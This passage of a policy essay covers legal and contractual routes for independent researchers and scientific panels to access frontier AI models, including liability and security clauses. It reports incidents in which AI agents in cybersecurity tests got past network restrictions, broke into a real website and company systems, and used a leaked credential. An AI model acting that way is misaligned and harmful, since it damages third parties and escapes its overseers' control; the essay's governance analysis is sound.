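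On paper, this is more useful to independent researchers than anything in Article 40. Its weakness is that developers choose the evaluators. They must publish suitable criteria for applications, but nobody else has to apply those criteria or hear appeals. The Code leaves "adequate" access and an "adequate" number of evaluators to judgement, so a company could admit only a few groups it already trusts.

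Neither law creates a broker, because lawmakers split a broker's tasks among different parties. National regulators choose researchers under the Digital Services Act but can order access only to data. The Commission can order access to models under the AI Act, but only for its own evaluations. Developers give outsiders access to models under the Code but choose those outsiders themselves. A signatory could voluntarily close part of this gap, apparently without breaching the Code, by announcing that it would accept any evaluator whom an independent clearinghouse had approved.

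### British and American plans

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act, which became law on 19 June 2025, allows but does not require the government to create a framework for researchers to get information from online services. A month later, Ofcom published its report on how such a framework might work, drawing on 39 written responses as well as meetings with researchers and companies.

Ofcom's first option was to clarify what existing law allows, such as collecting public posts automatically or asking users to donate their own data. This would be the least disruptive option, but Ofcom thought it unlikely to give researchers access to much internal information. The second was to have companies accredit researchers and handle appeals themselves, while a regulator enforced the companies' duties.

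The third option was an independent intermediary with new legal powers. Ofcom compared three kinds. The one most like a clearinghouse for AI is what Ofcom calls "notice to service", which handles requests for specific datasets. The same arrangement could work for a model, with researchers requesting functions instead of data.

Britain's Online Safety Act defines independent research much more broadly than Article 40 does, as research on behalf of anyone except the provider of a regulated service. The artist who could not use OpenAI's programme without an affiliation might qualify, and so might a commercial auditor. An AI company that runs no regulated service could also qualify, even to study a rival's model, so a British clearinghouse would have to add a test for competing interests. The government does not appear to have used its power to create a framework yet, and that power is limited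 to online safety, which would exclude much research on AI models.

In the United States, senators from both parties have proposed the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act several times since 2021. Under the bill, researchers at universities and nonprofits would submit projects to the National Science Foundation. If the foundation approved a project, the platform would have to provide the data under privacy and security rules, and the Federal Trade Commission would enforce that requirement. The bill separates scientific review from enforcement, as Harrington and Vermeulen later recommended for AI. It would also protect platforms from lawsuits over data they were required to release, and researchers from lawsuits over collecting public data within set safeguards.

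The bill applies to services where people mainly look at content from other users, so it would not cover an ordinary chatbot. The 2023 version lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025, and no version appears to have become law, so the bill is mainly useful to a clearinghouse as a draft.

| Law or code | Who chooses the researchers | What they can get | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
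| Digital Services Act, Article 40(4) | National regulators | Data held by designated services | In force; no known approval |
| AI Act, Article 92 | The Commission, for its own evaluations | Models, including source code | In force; enforceable since August 2026 |
| EU Code of Practice | Developers | Marketed models, including versions with few safeguards | Voluntary; in use since 2025 |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act | Left to future rules | Information on online safety | In force; framework apparently not created |
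| US Platform Accountability and Transparency Act | National Science Foundation | Data held by large platforms | Not enacted |

### What a statute would need

A statute for a model clearinghouse could borrow much of its text from these laws, but it would first have to define which developers it covered. A threshold based on the number of users, like the one in the Digital Services Act, would miss a powerful model with few customers or one not yet on sale. The AI Act's category of general-purpose models with systemic risk is a better starting point because it is based on capabilities, and a model is presumed to qualify if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations.

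The statute would have to replace Article 40's undefined "data" with a list of functions, such as token probabilities, fine-tuning and reading activations. Article 92's phrase "appropriate technical means" shows how to word the general duty. An explicit obligation to run researchers' experiments would prevent the objection that the results do not exist yet. Under a power like Article 40(13), the clearinghouse or a regulator could update the list as new functions appear, without waiting for parliament.

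The conditions for researchers could largely follow those in Article 40(8) of the Digital Services Act, including independence from commercial interests, disclosure of funding, adequate security and free publication. The British definition of independent research would admit researchers without a university affiliation, provided the clearinghouse also checked whether they worked for a rival company. The American bill has the clearest wording on the approval decision, because the science foundation's approval would trigger the company's duty to supply the data. A European statute could let the clearinghouse approve projects and require the regulator to issue the order automatically unless it found a legal error.

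Reviewers could sign the declaration in Article 14 of the Commission's regulation. A clearinghouse that depended on donations from developers would not satisfy that declaration, so its funding would have to come from public money or a compulsory levy. Article 43 of the Digital Services Act sets a precedent for such a levy by requiring designated services to pay the Commission a yearly supervision fee.

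Article 40(5) lists a few grounds for objection, and Article 40(6) requires the company to propose an alternative. Both rules would suit AI models well. A developer that considered activations too sensitive might offer to run the political scientist's classifier on its own servers and return only the accuracy. Requests for ordinary functions would need deadlines much shorter than 80 working days, and the longer period would apply only to requests that could expose a model's design. Article 13 of the regulation would need to change to let researchers start mediation too, including when a developer delivered late.

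The statute could take its terms of use from several sources. Article 15 of the regulation would stop developers from adding restrictions after approval. The statute would make the Code's 30-day limit on delaying publication and its ban on retaliation legally binding, and the American bill's immunity would protect developers from being sued for complying. None of these laws requires a company to keep an old model running for researchers. A reasoned request under Article 10 of the regulation has start and end dates, and the statute could require the developer to keep the requested version available until the end date.

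Researchers would also need to know that they had the same model as the public. Article 15 requires documentation but no independent check of what the company supplies. Under Article 72 of the Digital Services Act, the Commission can order designated services to give it access to their databases and algorithms. A statute could give the clearinghouse's inspectors a similar power, limited to comparing the researchers' model with the public one. A developer that supplied the wrong model or none should face a penalty large enough to deter, and the AI Act's fines are an obvious template.

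## Access for international scientific panels, 2024–2026

Inspectors under such a statute would examine one developer at a time. To understand the evidence about frontier models as a whole, governments turn to scientific assessment bodies, which review existing research and report what scientists agree on, where they disagree and what is still unknown. Unlike the facilities modelled on CERN, these bodies usually don't run experiments.

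The best-known international scientific panel is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Its scientists rely on peer-reviewed papers, and representatives of 195 governments approve the summary line by line. The whole process takes five to seven years, according to *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis et al., 2024).

They doubt that the IPCC's method would work for the most advanced AI. Important papers often appear without peer review because their authors want to publish quickly, and companies keep much of the latest data on what models can do and how people use them private. Researchers often have nothing to compare with a developer's internal test, whereas climate scientists can check a temperature record against records from other stations.

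Some other international panels accept a wider range of evidence. The biodiversity panel, IPBES, uses government and nonprofit reports that have not been peer reviewed, but that doesn't help with unpublished results. The UN's committee on atomic radiation receives data directly from governments, which is closer to what an AI panel would need from companies. Pouget and colleagues still consider it a poor model for AI, partly because radiation science changes slowly and the committee doesn't address the technology's economic benefits.

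### The International AI Safety Report

The British government commissioned the International AI Safety Report at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, with support from 28 countries and the EU. The report has no mandate from a treaty or UN resolution. The government chose Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, as chair. According to the UK government's notice *International AI Safety Report*, the interim version came out in May 2024 and the first full report in January 2025. The second full report came out in February 2026.

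The International AI Safety Report, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, summarises research on what advanced AI can do, what risks it poses and how to reduce them. An advisory panel comments on the content. According to the UK government's membership list of July 2025, its members were nominated by 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD. Pouget and colleagues note that the UK government wrote the report's procedures alone and gave the chair full editorial control.

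The interim report used only published sources, and its writers had no procedure for including proprietary or classified data. Companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI later commented on the second report. This let them correct mistakes, but comments on a draft are much less useful to the writers than the test results on which those comments are based.

### The UN's scientific panel

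The UN General Assembly founded the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI with resolution 79/325 of 26 August 2025. More than 2,600 people applied for its 40 places, according to Digital Watch's *Independent UN AI panel formed to guide evidence-based global governance*. The members come from 37 countries and serve in a personal capacity. Bengio chairs this panel too, with the Philippine journalist Maria Ressa.

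The panel writes an annual report and shorter briefs on urgent subjects. Both should be relevant to policy without recommending any, and neither may cover military AI. The panel's findings do not need the UN's approval, according to the United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), so it has more freedom over them than the IPCC has over its summaries.

The *Preliminary Report* (July 2026), the first report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, states that government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share, so assurance of safety depends largely on developers' goodwill. It cites the second International AI Safety Report for this point. It also discusses classifiers that use a model's activations to predict whether the model is being honest. Outsiders could check such a classifier on a closed model only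 if developers gave trusted evaluators deeper access.

The panel does not request that access for itself, but it suggests that the UN could host a permanent forum for developers, governments and scientists. Companies might brief the panel there, although the report does not propose this.

Two months later, the panel had to assess an event that had taken place largely inside a company. Between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and evaluations got past network restrictions and broke into parts of OpenAI's systems and those of the model repository Hugging Face. The panel's brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, draws on the two companies' disclosures, an investigation by the evaluator METR and wider research. The panel could compare the companies' accounts with an outsider's, but the page presenting the brief mentions no confidential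 evidence from the companies.

The brief also notes that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to spot every emerging pattern. This is a good argument for a panel that receives confidential reports from several developers. If five companies each saw the same fault once, each might dismiss it as a fluke, but a panel with all five reports could see that it was common.

Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) argue in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* that the panel treats the incident mainly as a fault in the model rather than a failure of corporate oversight, and that it reads too much intention into the agents' written reasoning. Scientists with the complete logs could still disagree on both points, though the logs might show what safeguards OpenAI had in place and who was supposed to be watching.

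### The EU's scientific panel and Article 91

The EU's AI Act provides for a scientific panel with a narrower purpose. Under Article 68, independent experts help the Commission's AI Office develop tests, advise it on which models pose systemic risks and alert it to new risks. A Commission regulation of March 2025 sets the terms for the panel, which can have up to 60 members. Members must be independent of AI developers, publish a declaration of interests and keep what they learn confidential.

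The panel cannot itself demand anything from a developer, but under Article 91(3) it can ask the Commission to do so. For example, if its members suspect that a chatbot's flattery is worsening users' delusions, they could ask the Commission to demand the developer's internal test results.

1. The panel writes to the Commission, explaining which results it wants and why it needs them for its work.
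2. The Commission considers whether access is necessary and proportionate. It may then send the developer a request for information, but it does not have to.
3. The request states its legal basis and purpose, lists the information, sets a deadline and warns of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.
4. The developer must supply the information. Panel members can use it for their task but must protect any trade secrets.

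Under Article 90, the panel can also send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the Act's test for systemic risk. The alert must name a contact at the developer and set out the facts and the panel's reasons. The Commission informs the board of national representatives and may then request documents or use its power to evaluate the model.

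The Commission has discretion under both articles, so it could turn down a well-argued request because it was short of staff or wanted to avoid a dispute with a developer. Article 91 covers only information, so panel members could not use it to run their own prompts on an unreleased model, though the Commission can appoint them to its evaluations.

The duty of confidentiality would also limit what the public learns. Panel members could use the flattery results to advise the AI Office, but they could not simply publish them the way the UN panel publishes its findings. The route therefore suits enforcement better than public assessment.

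No qualified alert or request on the panel's behalf appears to be public, and the panel does not appear to have published its own assessment. Someone may still have used the route, because the Commission might keep a request confidential. The Commission's enforcement powers are only a few months old.

### Briefings, unreleased models and commissioned tests

As of December 2026, none of the three panels appears to have privileged access to closed models, and only the EU panel has a legal way to obtain companies' unpublished information. The main proposals to give a panel greater access were made between October 2023 and April 2025, before the UN panel existed.

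In October 2023, Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who was then running another AI company, and Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, proposed an International Panel on AI Safety in *We need an AI equivalent of the IPCC* (Suleyman and Schmidt, 2023). The panel would gather research but not do its own. Companies would report to it because they trusted it, even before any law required them to. Where it could not get "full access", it would collect whatever information was public.

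Eight days later the two published design principles with five others, including Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Their *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)* (Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2023) said that the panel should protect companies' intellectual property so that they would be comfortable sharing detailed information. It did not explain how the panel would check this information.

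Pouget and colleagues propose trusted intermediaries between companies and scientists. An intermediary would collect material such as test results and statistics on how people use models, remove or combine sensitive details, and pass the material on. Reporting duties or a legal safe harbour might encourage companies to supply accurate data. Pouget and colleagues suggest that government AI safety institutes do this, but a clearinghouse could too, since it would already have contracts with developers and employ staff who can judge what is sensitive.

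Morse, Trager and Lall (2025), in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, proposed giving companies a regular channel to the UN panel without giving them seats on its main committee. Experts with no current ties to industry or government would write the annual report. A separate industry council would meet these experts at least three times a year and comment on drafts. Morse and colleagues expected companies to share more at regular meetings than they would otherwise.

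Businesses preferred a more modest role for the panel. In its comments on the draft UN resolution, the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC, 2025) stressed intellectual property and wanted the panel to collate findings from bodies such as the OECD and the AI safety institutes. The panel would then learn only what those bodies had obtained and were free to share.

These proposals mostly concern confidential briefings, in which a company tells a panel things that it has not published. Briefings are cheap and fit a panel's ordinary work, but companies can choose what to mention. Suppose that a dangerous model passes a certain safety test one time in five by luck, and that its developer runs the test ten times. The chance that it has at least one pass to report is:

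1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89 per cent

A briefing that mentioned only the passing result would be accurate but misleading. A panel would need to ask how many tests the developer ran and see all the results.

None of the proposals clearly includes access to unreleased models, although Suleyman and Schmidt's undefined "full access" might. Such access would not suit an assessment panel very well. Experts with other full-time jobs could do little in the week that outside evaluators sometimes get, and an annual report would often appear after the model's release. Government institutes that already test unreleased models could give the panel their findings.

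A panel could also commission tests from other researchers. The UN panel links chatbot flattery to severe mental health incidents, including deaths. If five developers briefed it on this, each might describe a different test. With access through a clearinghouse, the political scientist could ask all five developers' models the same questions, and the panel could review her published paper like any other.

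Suleyman and Schmidt might object to this, because they wanted their panel to avoid conflicts of interest by staying out of primary research. A panel that paid for a study and then judged its quality would have such a conflict. The conflict would be smaller if the panel only identified the gap in the evidence and a clearinghouse or foundation chose and paid the researchers.

### Secrecy, rival states and dependence

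Anyone who doubts the IPCC's account of a paper can read the paper, but if a panel relied on a confidential briefing, outside scientists would have to trust the panel's summary. Some critics already find the UN panel too opaque, even without secret evidence. *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) calls for the panel to publish summaries of its meetings and the evidence people submit to it. Companies would probably say much less in a briefing if they expected the panel to publish what they said.

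The combined, anonymous data that Pouget and colleagues propose would be easier to publish, but readers still could not check the original records. A panel could also keep a public register of which company supplied each confidential item, what kind of evidence it was and which conclusions relied on it. It could refuse to base any main finding on confidential evidence alone.

I think wider access for researchers is a better way to study how a model behaves, because their papers would be open to everyone. Secrecy is easier to justify for records of security incidents or users' conversations, which no outside experiment could reproduce.

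The UN panel has two members each from the United States, China and Germany, and others from countries including Russia, Iran and Israel. An American developer might also hesitate to describe its unreleased models to that group, and the US government might object. Members serve in a personal capacity, but this would not necessarily protect them from pressure at home.

A panel could restrict briefings to members from countries the developer trusted, but the other members would have to sign conclusions without seeing the evidence for them. Much of the UN panel's value also comes from its broad membership. Tony Oweke, who represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that such bodies have to balance scientific credibility with political legitimacy. Pouget and colleagues consider China's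 inclusion crucial to any report on advanced AI.

An intermediary could give every panel member the same summary instead of the raw data. This would reduce the risk of leaks, but all members would need to trust whoever wrote the summary, and Chinese scientists might not accept an American or British institute in that role. Two institutes from rival countries could check the summary together, if developers would let both see the data. For questions that do not require secret information, such as how often a released model flatters its users, teams in several countries could more simply run the same test through a clearinghouse.

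Privileged access could also make a panel dependent on the companies it assesses. Members who hoped for another briefing the next year would have a reason to soften their report. Pouget and colleagues warn that competition, legal worries and conflicts of interest could affect what companies share. Two of the seven people behind the 2023 design principles ran AI companies at the time. That is a reason to examine who would control the flow of information, though it doesn't make the principles wrong.

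The UN panel already faces questions about its funding. Tucker and colleagues list its donors as Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, and criticize the panel for disclosing neither the amounts nor any conditions. They stress that this is not evidence of capture. Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, goes further and alleges close ties between the panel and donors who financed the AI companies it has assessed. A panel that relied on companies' goodwill for information would need safeguards for that as well as for its funding.

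However, refusing all briefings would not make a panel independent. Tucker and colleagues also point out that the UN panel's claims about AI capabilities rest heavily on evidence from developers and groups close to them, even though the panel warns against developers assessing their own systems. A panel would depend less on companies if it could demand the complete results instead of reading only what they chose to publish.

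Legal powers to obtain data would help most, because a developer could not punish a critical report by withholding the next set of data. The EU panel comes closest to having them, although it needs the Commission's agreement for each request. Panels without legal powers could publish what information they requested and which companies refused. Governments would then know which gaps in the evidence a developer could have filled.

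## Standard agreements on liability, indemnity and security, 2024–2026

A law or a voluntary promise may commit a developer to giving access, but researchers usually can't start until somebody has signed a contract. In the European pilot, contract terms kept researchers from TikTok's data after reviewers had approved their study. A clearinghouse with a standard agreement could negotiate the hard terms once and reuse them for every project.

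Nobody appears to have published an agreement that covers the developer, the broker, the researcher's institution and the researcher. Parts of one exist, including a draft promise not to sue researchers, a US government contract for testing chatbots, extracts from OpenAI's contracts with outside testers, and a list of security measures from a British think tank.

### What the parties have to agree

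The table sets out ten matters that an agreement would have to settle, and what each side would probably want.

| Clause | Developer | Researcher and institution | Broker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted use | A short list of functions for one approved study | Room to follow an unexpected result | Limits it can check from logs |
| Confidentiality | Secrecy for anything about unreleased models | Secrecy for test prompts; freedom to discuss faults | One definition for all developers |
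| Publication and redaction | Time to fix flaws and remove secrets | A deadline, and no veto over conclusions | Power to rule on disputed cuts |
| Security duties | Strict rules, met before access starts | Rules an ordinary department can afford | The same standard everywhere |
| Breach notice | A warning within hours | Time to establish what happened | To hear as soon as the developer does |
| Liability cap | A high cap, or none for theft | A sum it can actually pay | A cap no higher than its insurance |
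| Indemnity | Cover if outsiders sue over misuse | Cover if outsiders sue over approved work | Not to pay for other people's mistakes |
| Insurance | Proof that cover exists | Somebody else to pay the premium | One policy for all users |
| Termination | Power to cut off access at once | Notice, and time to finish | Reasons first, except in an emergency |
| Disputes | Private proceedings near its headquarters | A quick, cheap and neutral ruling | One forum that binds everyone |

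Security should be among the easier subjects to agree on. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft, wants outside assessors to receive only the minimum information necessary and to show that they can protect sensitive material before they receive it. A university could accept the second condition if one inspection counted for every developer. A broker could carry out that inspection.

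It is harder to agree on who pays for losses. A liability cap limits what one party can claim from another. An indemnity requires one party to cover another's losses, including those from outsiders' lawsuits. Suppose a criminal uses instructions that a model wrote during a study, and a victim sues the researcher. The researcher would want the developer to pay if she had followed her approved plan, while the developer would want her university to pay because the instructions came from her account. A reasonable compromise would be for each party to cover claims resulting from its own breach of the rules, and for the broker's insurance to cover the rest.

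The agreement would also need to define what counts as a loss. Charnock and colleagues include reputational damage among the possible harms of deeper access, since a company could suffer if its model's worrying behaviour became public. If a developer could claim compensation for that damage, a researcher might have to pay for publishing a true result. The liability clause should therefore exclude losses caused by accurate findings published under the agreed procedure.

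### Terms already in use

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes extracts from the company's contracts with organisations that test its models before release. The testers may use their work for non-commercial research but need OpenAI's written approval before publishing. The company says it reviews drafts for confidentiality and factual accuracy. The extracts include no deadline for OpenAI's decision and no right of appeal.

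Confidential information includes the outputs of any version that OpenAI has not released to the public by the planned publication date. This rule does little harm to a tester who examines an early version of a model that goes on sale a month later, but it matters much more for a version without safety training, which the company may never release. Under one extract, most secrecy ends after two years, but trade secrets are protected for as long as they remain trade secrets.

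Another extract makes the contract's terms confidential too, so a tester could not easily show a colleague what it had accepted. This has begun to change. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports that OpenAI agreed to let Apollo publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work inside the company. Transluce also commits to describing the conditions its staff will work under, in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. A published standard agreement would give every researcher this right automatically.

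The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses different terms in its ARIA programme, which studies how people interact with chatbots. Under NIST's *Data Transfer Agreement for Proprietary Software, Proprietary Data, and Non-Proprietary Data*, the company keeps the chatbot on its own servers and gives NIST the software and credentials to connect to it. The agreement classes the chatbot's replies as non-proprietary, so NIST can publish them and its analysis without the company's approval once its contractors have removed the users' identities.

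Either side can end the NIST agreement with 30 days' notice, but NIST may keep using the replies it already has, so a company could not suppress early results it disliked by leaving. NIST must delete the connecting software and credentials within 60 days of the project's end, though it may keep one copy for its records. It also remains responsible for the duties it passes to contractors, which is a useful rule for a broker that hires a technical company to run its interface.

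Companies may find these terms easy to accept because users give the chatbots mild tasks, such as planning meals or discussing a television series without giving away the plot. NIST also promises that the tests are exploratory and not for oversight or certification. A developer would be much less willing to let a broker publish whatever a model without safeguards wrote about explosives.

| | OpenAI's extracts | NIST's agreement |
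|---|---|---|
| Who decides on publication | OpenAI, in writing | NIST |
| Status of model outputs | Confidential if the version is unreleased | Non-proprietary |
| When duties end | Most secrecy ends after two years, under one extract | Deletion within 60 days of the project's end |
| Deadline for reporting a breach | None in the extracts | None |
| Who pays for a loss | Not covered in the extracts | Left to US federal law |

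Agreements for sensitive personal data, such as EDMO's model contract, deal better with breaches. A clearinghouse could combine their notification duties with NIST's approach to publication, at least for models that are already on sale. It could also have the researcher's institution sign the agreement, as the University of Michigan's archive does. Signing would give the institution a reason to check how its staff handle the material.

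### What a safe harbour promises

The safe harbours that Longpre and colleagues drafted in 2024 cover people who test a system without signing an individual contract. A company that adopts them backs its promise not to sue by treating good-faith research that follows its disclosure policy as "authorized" under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law. It also gives up claims under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which restricts breaking digital locks on copyrighted works, and waives any terms of service that would prohibit the research.

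In return, the researcher must test only the systems that the policy covers, avoid disrupting them and leave other people's data alone. If a flaw exposes such data, she must stop testing, report it at once and delete her copies.

Under the technical version, which protects researchers' accounts, the company must not restrict a study because the results could hurt its interests. It must also offer an access programme with independent review, hear appeals and reinstate accounts it wrongly suspended.

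In early 2024, Meta's and Anthropic's existing policies on security research let each company decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith. Longpre and colleagues regard removing this discretion as the most important condition of a legal safe harbour, because a promise gives little protection if the company can reinterpret it after an embarrassing paper. After reading an early draft of their proposal, OpenAI extended its safe harbour to academic research on model safety, though the exact scope of that protection remained unclear.

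A company can promise not to sue a researcher, but it cannot stop other people from suing or the state from prosecuting. In some countries it is a crime to make a model produce certain images, even for a test. The proposal's abstract refers to "indemnifying" safety research, but the draft terms contain no promise to pay anyone's costs. If an outsider sues, the company only has to make it known that the researcher acted in good faith.

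A brokered agreement could provide the financial protection that a safe harbour lacks, through an indemnity or insurance. An independent reviewer would have approved the plan before the work began, which would settle much of the question of good faith. Unlike a safe harbour, the agreement could also oblige the developer to supply functions such as access to activations.

Developers should still offer safe harbours to everyone else. The artist who tested Midjourney for copied images had no institutional support and might never have thought to apply to a clearinghouse. If companies protected only approved researchers, a clearinghouse could leave people like him worse off.

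### The RUSI task force

The most detailed published work on security duties is *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), which the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank, published in May 2026. The paper draws on interviews and three online workshops, which together involved 39 experts. RUSI's Secure Access to Frontier AI Taskforce held the workshops between October and December 2025, and participants and other specialists reviewed drafts early in 2026.

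Google supported the project, and staff from frontier developers attended the workshops. Developers have an interest in emphasising the dangers of access, but the task force also included people who want more access. Harrington and Vermeulen took part, as did Kevin Klyman, one of the researchers behind the safe harbour proposal.

The project's main product is an Access–Risk Matrix, which lists types of access down the side and security risks across the top, and rates each combination. "High" means the access is a primary means of attack, without which the attack would be much harder. "Medium" means it makes an attack meaningfully easier, and "low" means it contributes only indirectly. This table gives part of the matrix, with a dash where Hurel and colleagues gave no rating.

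| Type of access | Theft of the model | Bypassing safeguards | Accidental exposure | Stolen credentials | Access left open too long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts and outputs | Medium | High | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Reading internals | High | Medium | High | Medium | – |
| Changing internals | Medium | High | Medium | Medium | High |
| Training data | – | Low | High | Medium | – |
| Computing infrastructure | Medium | Low | Medium | High | High |

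Even ordinary prompting carries some risk of theft, because a model's answers can be used to train an imitation such as Alpaca. Hurel and colleagues consider permission to change a model's internals the most dangerous type of access overall, because an intruder could remove safeguards or plant a backdoor that affects later users.

They call the ratings indicative and expect others to revise them, as a clearinghouse would certainly have to. The matrix treats reading activations and reading weights as one type of access, with a high risk of theft. But the political scientist who wants to study flattery needs activations from a few layers, and she could get them through an interface that never releases the weights. The dashes, which mark cases the matrix doesn't rate, also need care. One such case is an account that could still read a model's internals after a study had ended, which would be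 dangerous.

For most of the risks, Hurel and colleagues then list technical, procedural and contractual measures:

- **Theft.** The developer keeps the weights in a secure enclave or another environment from which nobody can export them. Both sides log and review sessions, screen staff and agree on when to destroy data.
- **Stolen credentials.** Users log in with hardware security keys. The evaluator passes a security assessment before it gets access, and must report a breach.
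- **Access left open.** Accounts expire automatically, and somebody works through a checklist when a project ends.
- **Weaponisation.** Evaluators report dangerous capabilities to the developer within an agreed number of hours, and the contract protects research done in good faith.

The developer is responsible for every technical measure, while the evaluator shares responsibility for all the contractual measures and most of the procedures. This is sensible because only the developer can control how its interface works. It also means the developer should bear part of the loss if someone uses a stolen account to collect thousands of dangerous answers overnight and the interface raises no alarm.

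Some of the measures could obstruct legitimate research. Hurel and colleagues suggest a strict ban on "distillation-style" logging during an evaluation, which means collecting outputs that could be used to train an imitation of the model. The political scientist has to store thousands of answers and activations to train her classifier, so a loosely worded ban might cover her study. A standard agreement should allow any logging that the approved plan describes.

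The list has no separate entry for tampering with a model, which is the main danger of the type of access the matrix rates as riskiest. It also doesn't mention liability caps, indemnities or insurance. It is therefore a good starting point for the security clauses, but it doesn't settle who pays when they fail.

### When the model breaks the rules

Hurel and colleagues concentrated on human attackers and human error, and largely set aside cases in which the model itself misbehaves. Two such cases became public within three months of the report. OpenAI (2026) described how its models had reached real systems on the internet during cybersecurity tests by outside evaluators.

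In one case, Irregular, a security company, told a model that it had no internet access and asked it to break into a simulated target. But a configuration error had left the model connected to the internet. The simulated target happened to share its name with a real website, and the model broke into the real site.

In the other, the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave models internet access to download tools. It told them which networks they could attack but gave them no rules for using the rest of the internet. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol opened accounts with outside services and briefly put attack code on a publicly reachable server.

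A permitted-use clause for agents therefore has to cover the model's actions as well as the researcher's. After the incidents, OpenAI said it would review how it agrees on scope, internet access, credentials, monitoring and the conditions for stopping a test.

The institute's case also shows why a breach clause needs a deadline. Staff detected the activity on 28 July and contained it in about an hour, but did not tell OpenAI until 3 August, six days later. EU law gives organisations 72 hours to report most personal data breaches to a regulator. If its contract had set the same limit, the institute would have had to warn OpenAI by 31 July and could have supplied the details later.

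### Many developers' models behind one door

A broker could apply many of RUSI's measures more consistently than separate universities could. It could issue the same security keys to everyone, close accounts the day a project ended and employ people to read the logs. But it would also gather access to several developers' models in one place.

Suppose researchers hold 500 accounts, 100 with each of five developers. If universities manage the accounts separately and each has a 0.5 per cent chance of being stolen in a year, thieves will take an average of 2.5 accounts a year. Suppose a broker's better controls cut the chance to 0.1 per cent, or 0.5 accounts a year, but an intruder who got into the broker's own system could use all 500. If p is the yearly chance of such a break-in, the broker reduces the expected number of stolen accounts only if:

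0.5 + 500p < 2.5, so p < 0.4 per cent

That is less than one break-in every 250 years, a demanding standard for any organisation. If the broker kept each developer's accounts in a separate system, and an intruder could reach only one, the limit would rise to 2 per cent, or one break-in every 50 years. It would be safer still if the broker held no working credentials and instead sent each approval to the developer, which would check it and give the researcher a temporary account.

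The incidents of July 2026 show the danger of sharing. During the British tests, OpenAI's model used an access token that another company's agent had left in public view. Irregular found related incidents involving other developers' models in the same faulty environment. Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators who work for several companies may also unintentionally carry know-how between them, so a broker might have to assign different engineers to rival developers.

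### Who pays for a stolen account

In February 2023, Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and the full weights soon leaked onto a public file-sharing network. A leak of outputs would usually do less damage, but it would raise the same question of who should pay for the damage.

In a hypothetical case, a thief steals the login of a researcher testing a closed model without its safety training, collects 400 dangerous answers and posts them online. The university had not given the researcher the security key the rules required, and the broker had left the account open for two weeks after the study ended. An arbitrator puts 60 per cent of the blame on the university and 40 per cent on the broker. The developer spends €1 million on its investigation and new filters. The university's liability is capped at €250,000 and the broker's at €400,000.

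**The developer contracts only with the broker.** Meta used this arrangement in the European pilot. The broker is liable for everything done through its accounts, so it pays the developer €400,000, the most its contract allows, and the developer bears the remaining €600,000 of the loss. The broker can recover 60 per cent of its payment, or €240,000, from the university under a separate contract. The researcher pays nothing, provided the developer has promised not to sue her directly.

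**The developer contracts directly with the researcher.** She promised to keep her login safe, and her contract does not cap her liability, so she may owe the full €1 million. If she has only €20,000 in savings, the developer can recover at most that amount from her and bears the remaining €980,000. It might try to sue the university or the broker for negligence, but it has no contract with either. A safe harbour might not help her, because the developer could argue that she broke the safe harbour's rules by failing to protect the account.

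If the university, broker, developer and researcher all sign one agreement, each organisation pays for its own share of the blame up to its cap. The university owes €600,000, but its cap limits its payment to €250,000, so the developer bears the other €350,000. The broker pays €400,000. The researcher pays nothing because the agreement makes her liable only for deliberate misuse.

| Share of the €1 million loss | Developer and broker only | Developer and researcher | One agreement |
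|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | €600,000 | €980,000 | €350,000 |
| Broker | €160,000 | €0 | €400,000 |
| University | €240,000 | €0 | €250,000 |
| Researcher | €0 | €20,000 | €0 |

The direct contract is the worst option for both parties because it could ruin the researcher while recovering almost nothing for the developer. The two organisations that made the mistakes would also escape liability. The single agreement matches payment to blame most closely, but negotiating it from scratch for every study would be slow. The broker could instead publish one standard text that developers and universities join by signing a short form.

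Liability caps matter as much as the contract structure. If the developer contracted only with the broker and insisted on a €1 million cap, the broker would have to pay the whole loss and could recover only €250,000 from the university. Paying the other €750,000 might bankrupt the broker and end access for everyone. A broker should therefore never accept more liability to developers than its insurance and its users' contracts will cover.

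None of these contracts would bind third parties. The owner of the website that the model broke into during Irregular's test had not agreed to any of them, and could in principle sue any organisation involved. An indemnity would not prevent such a lawsuit, but it would determine who ultimately paid.

### Promises that public bodies cannot make

The example assumes that the university can pay €250,000 and that a court can make it do so. Many public institutions can't promise that. NIST's agreement contains no cap or indemnity and refers to federal statutes instead. One of them, the Federal Tort Claims Act, lets people sue the US government over some kinds of negligence by its employees. Another, the Anti-Deficiency Act, generally forbids agencies to commit money that Congress has not provided, so an agency normally cannot sign an open-ended indemnity.

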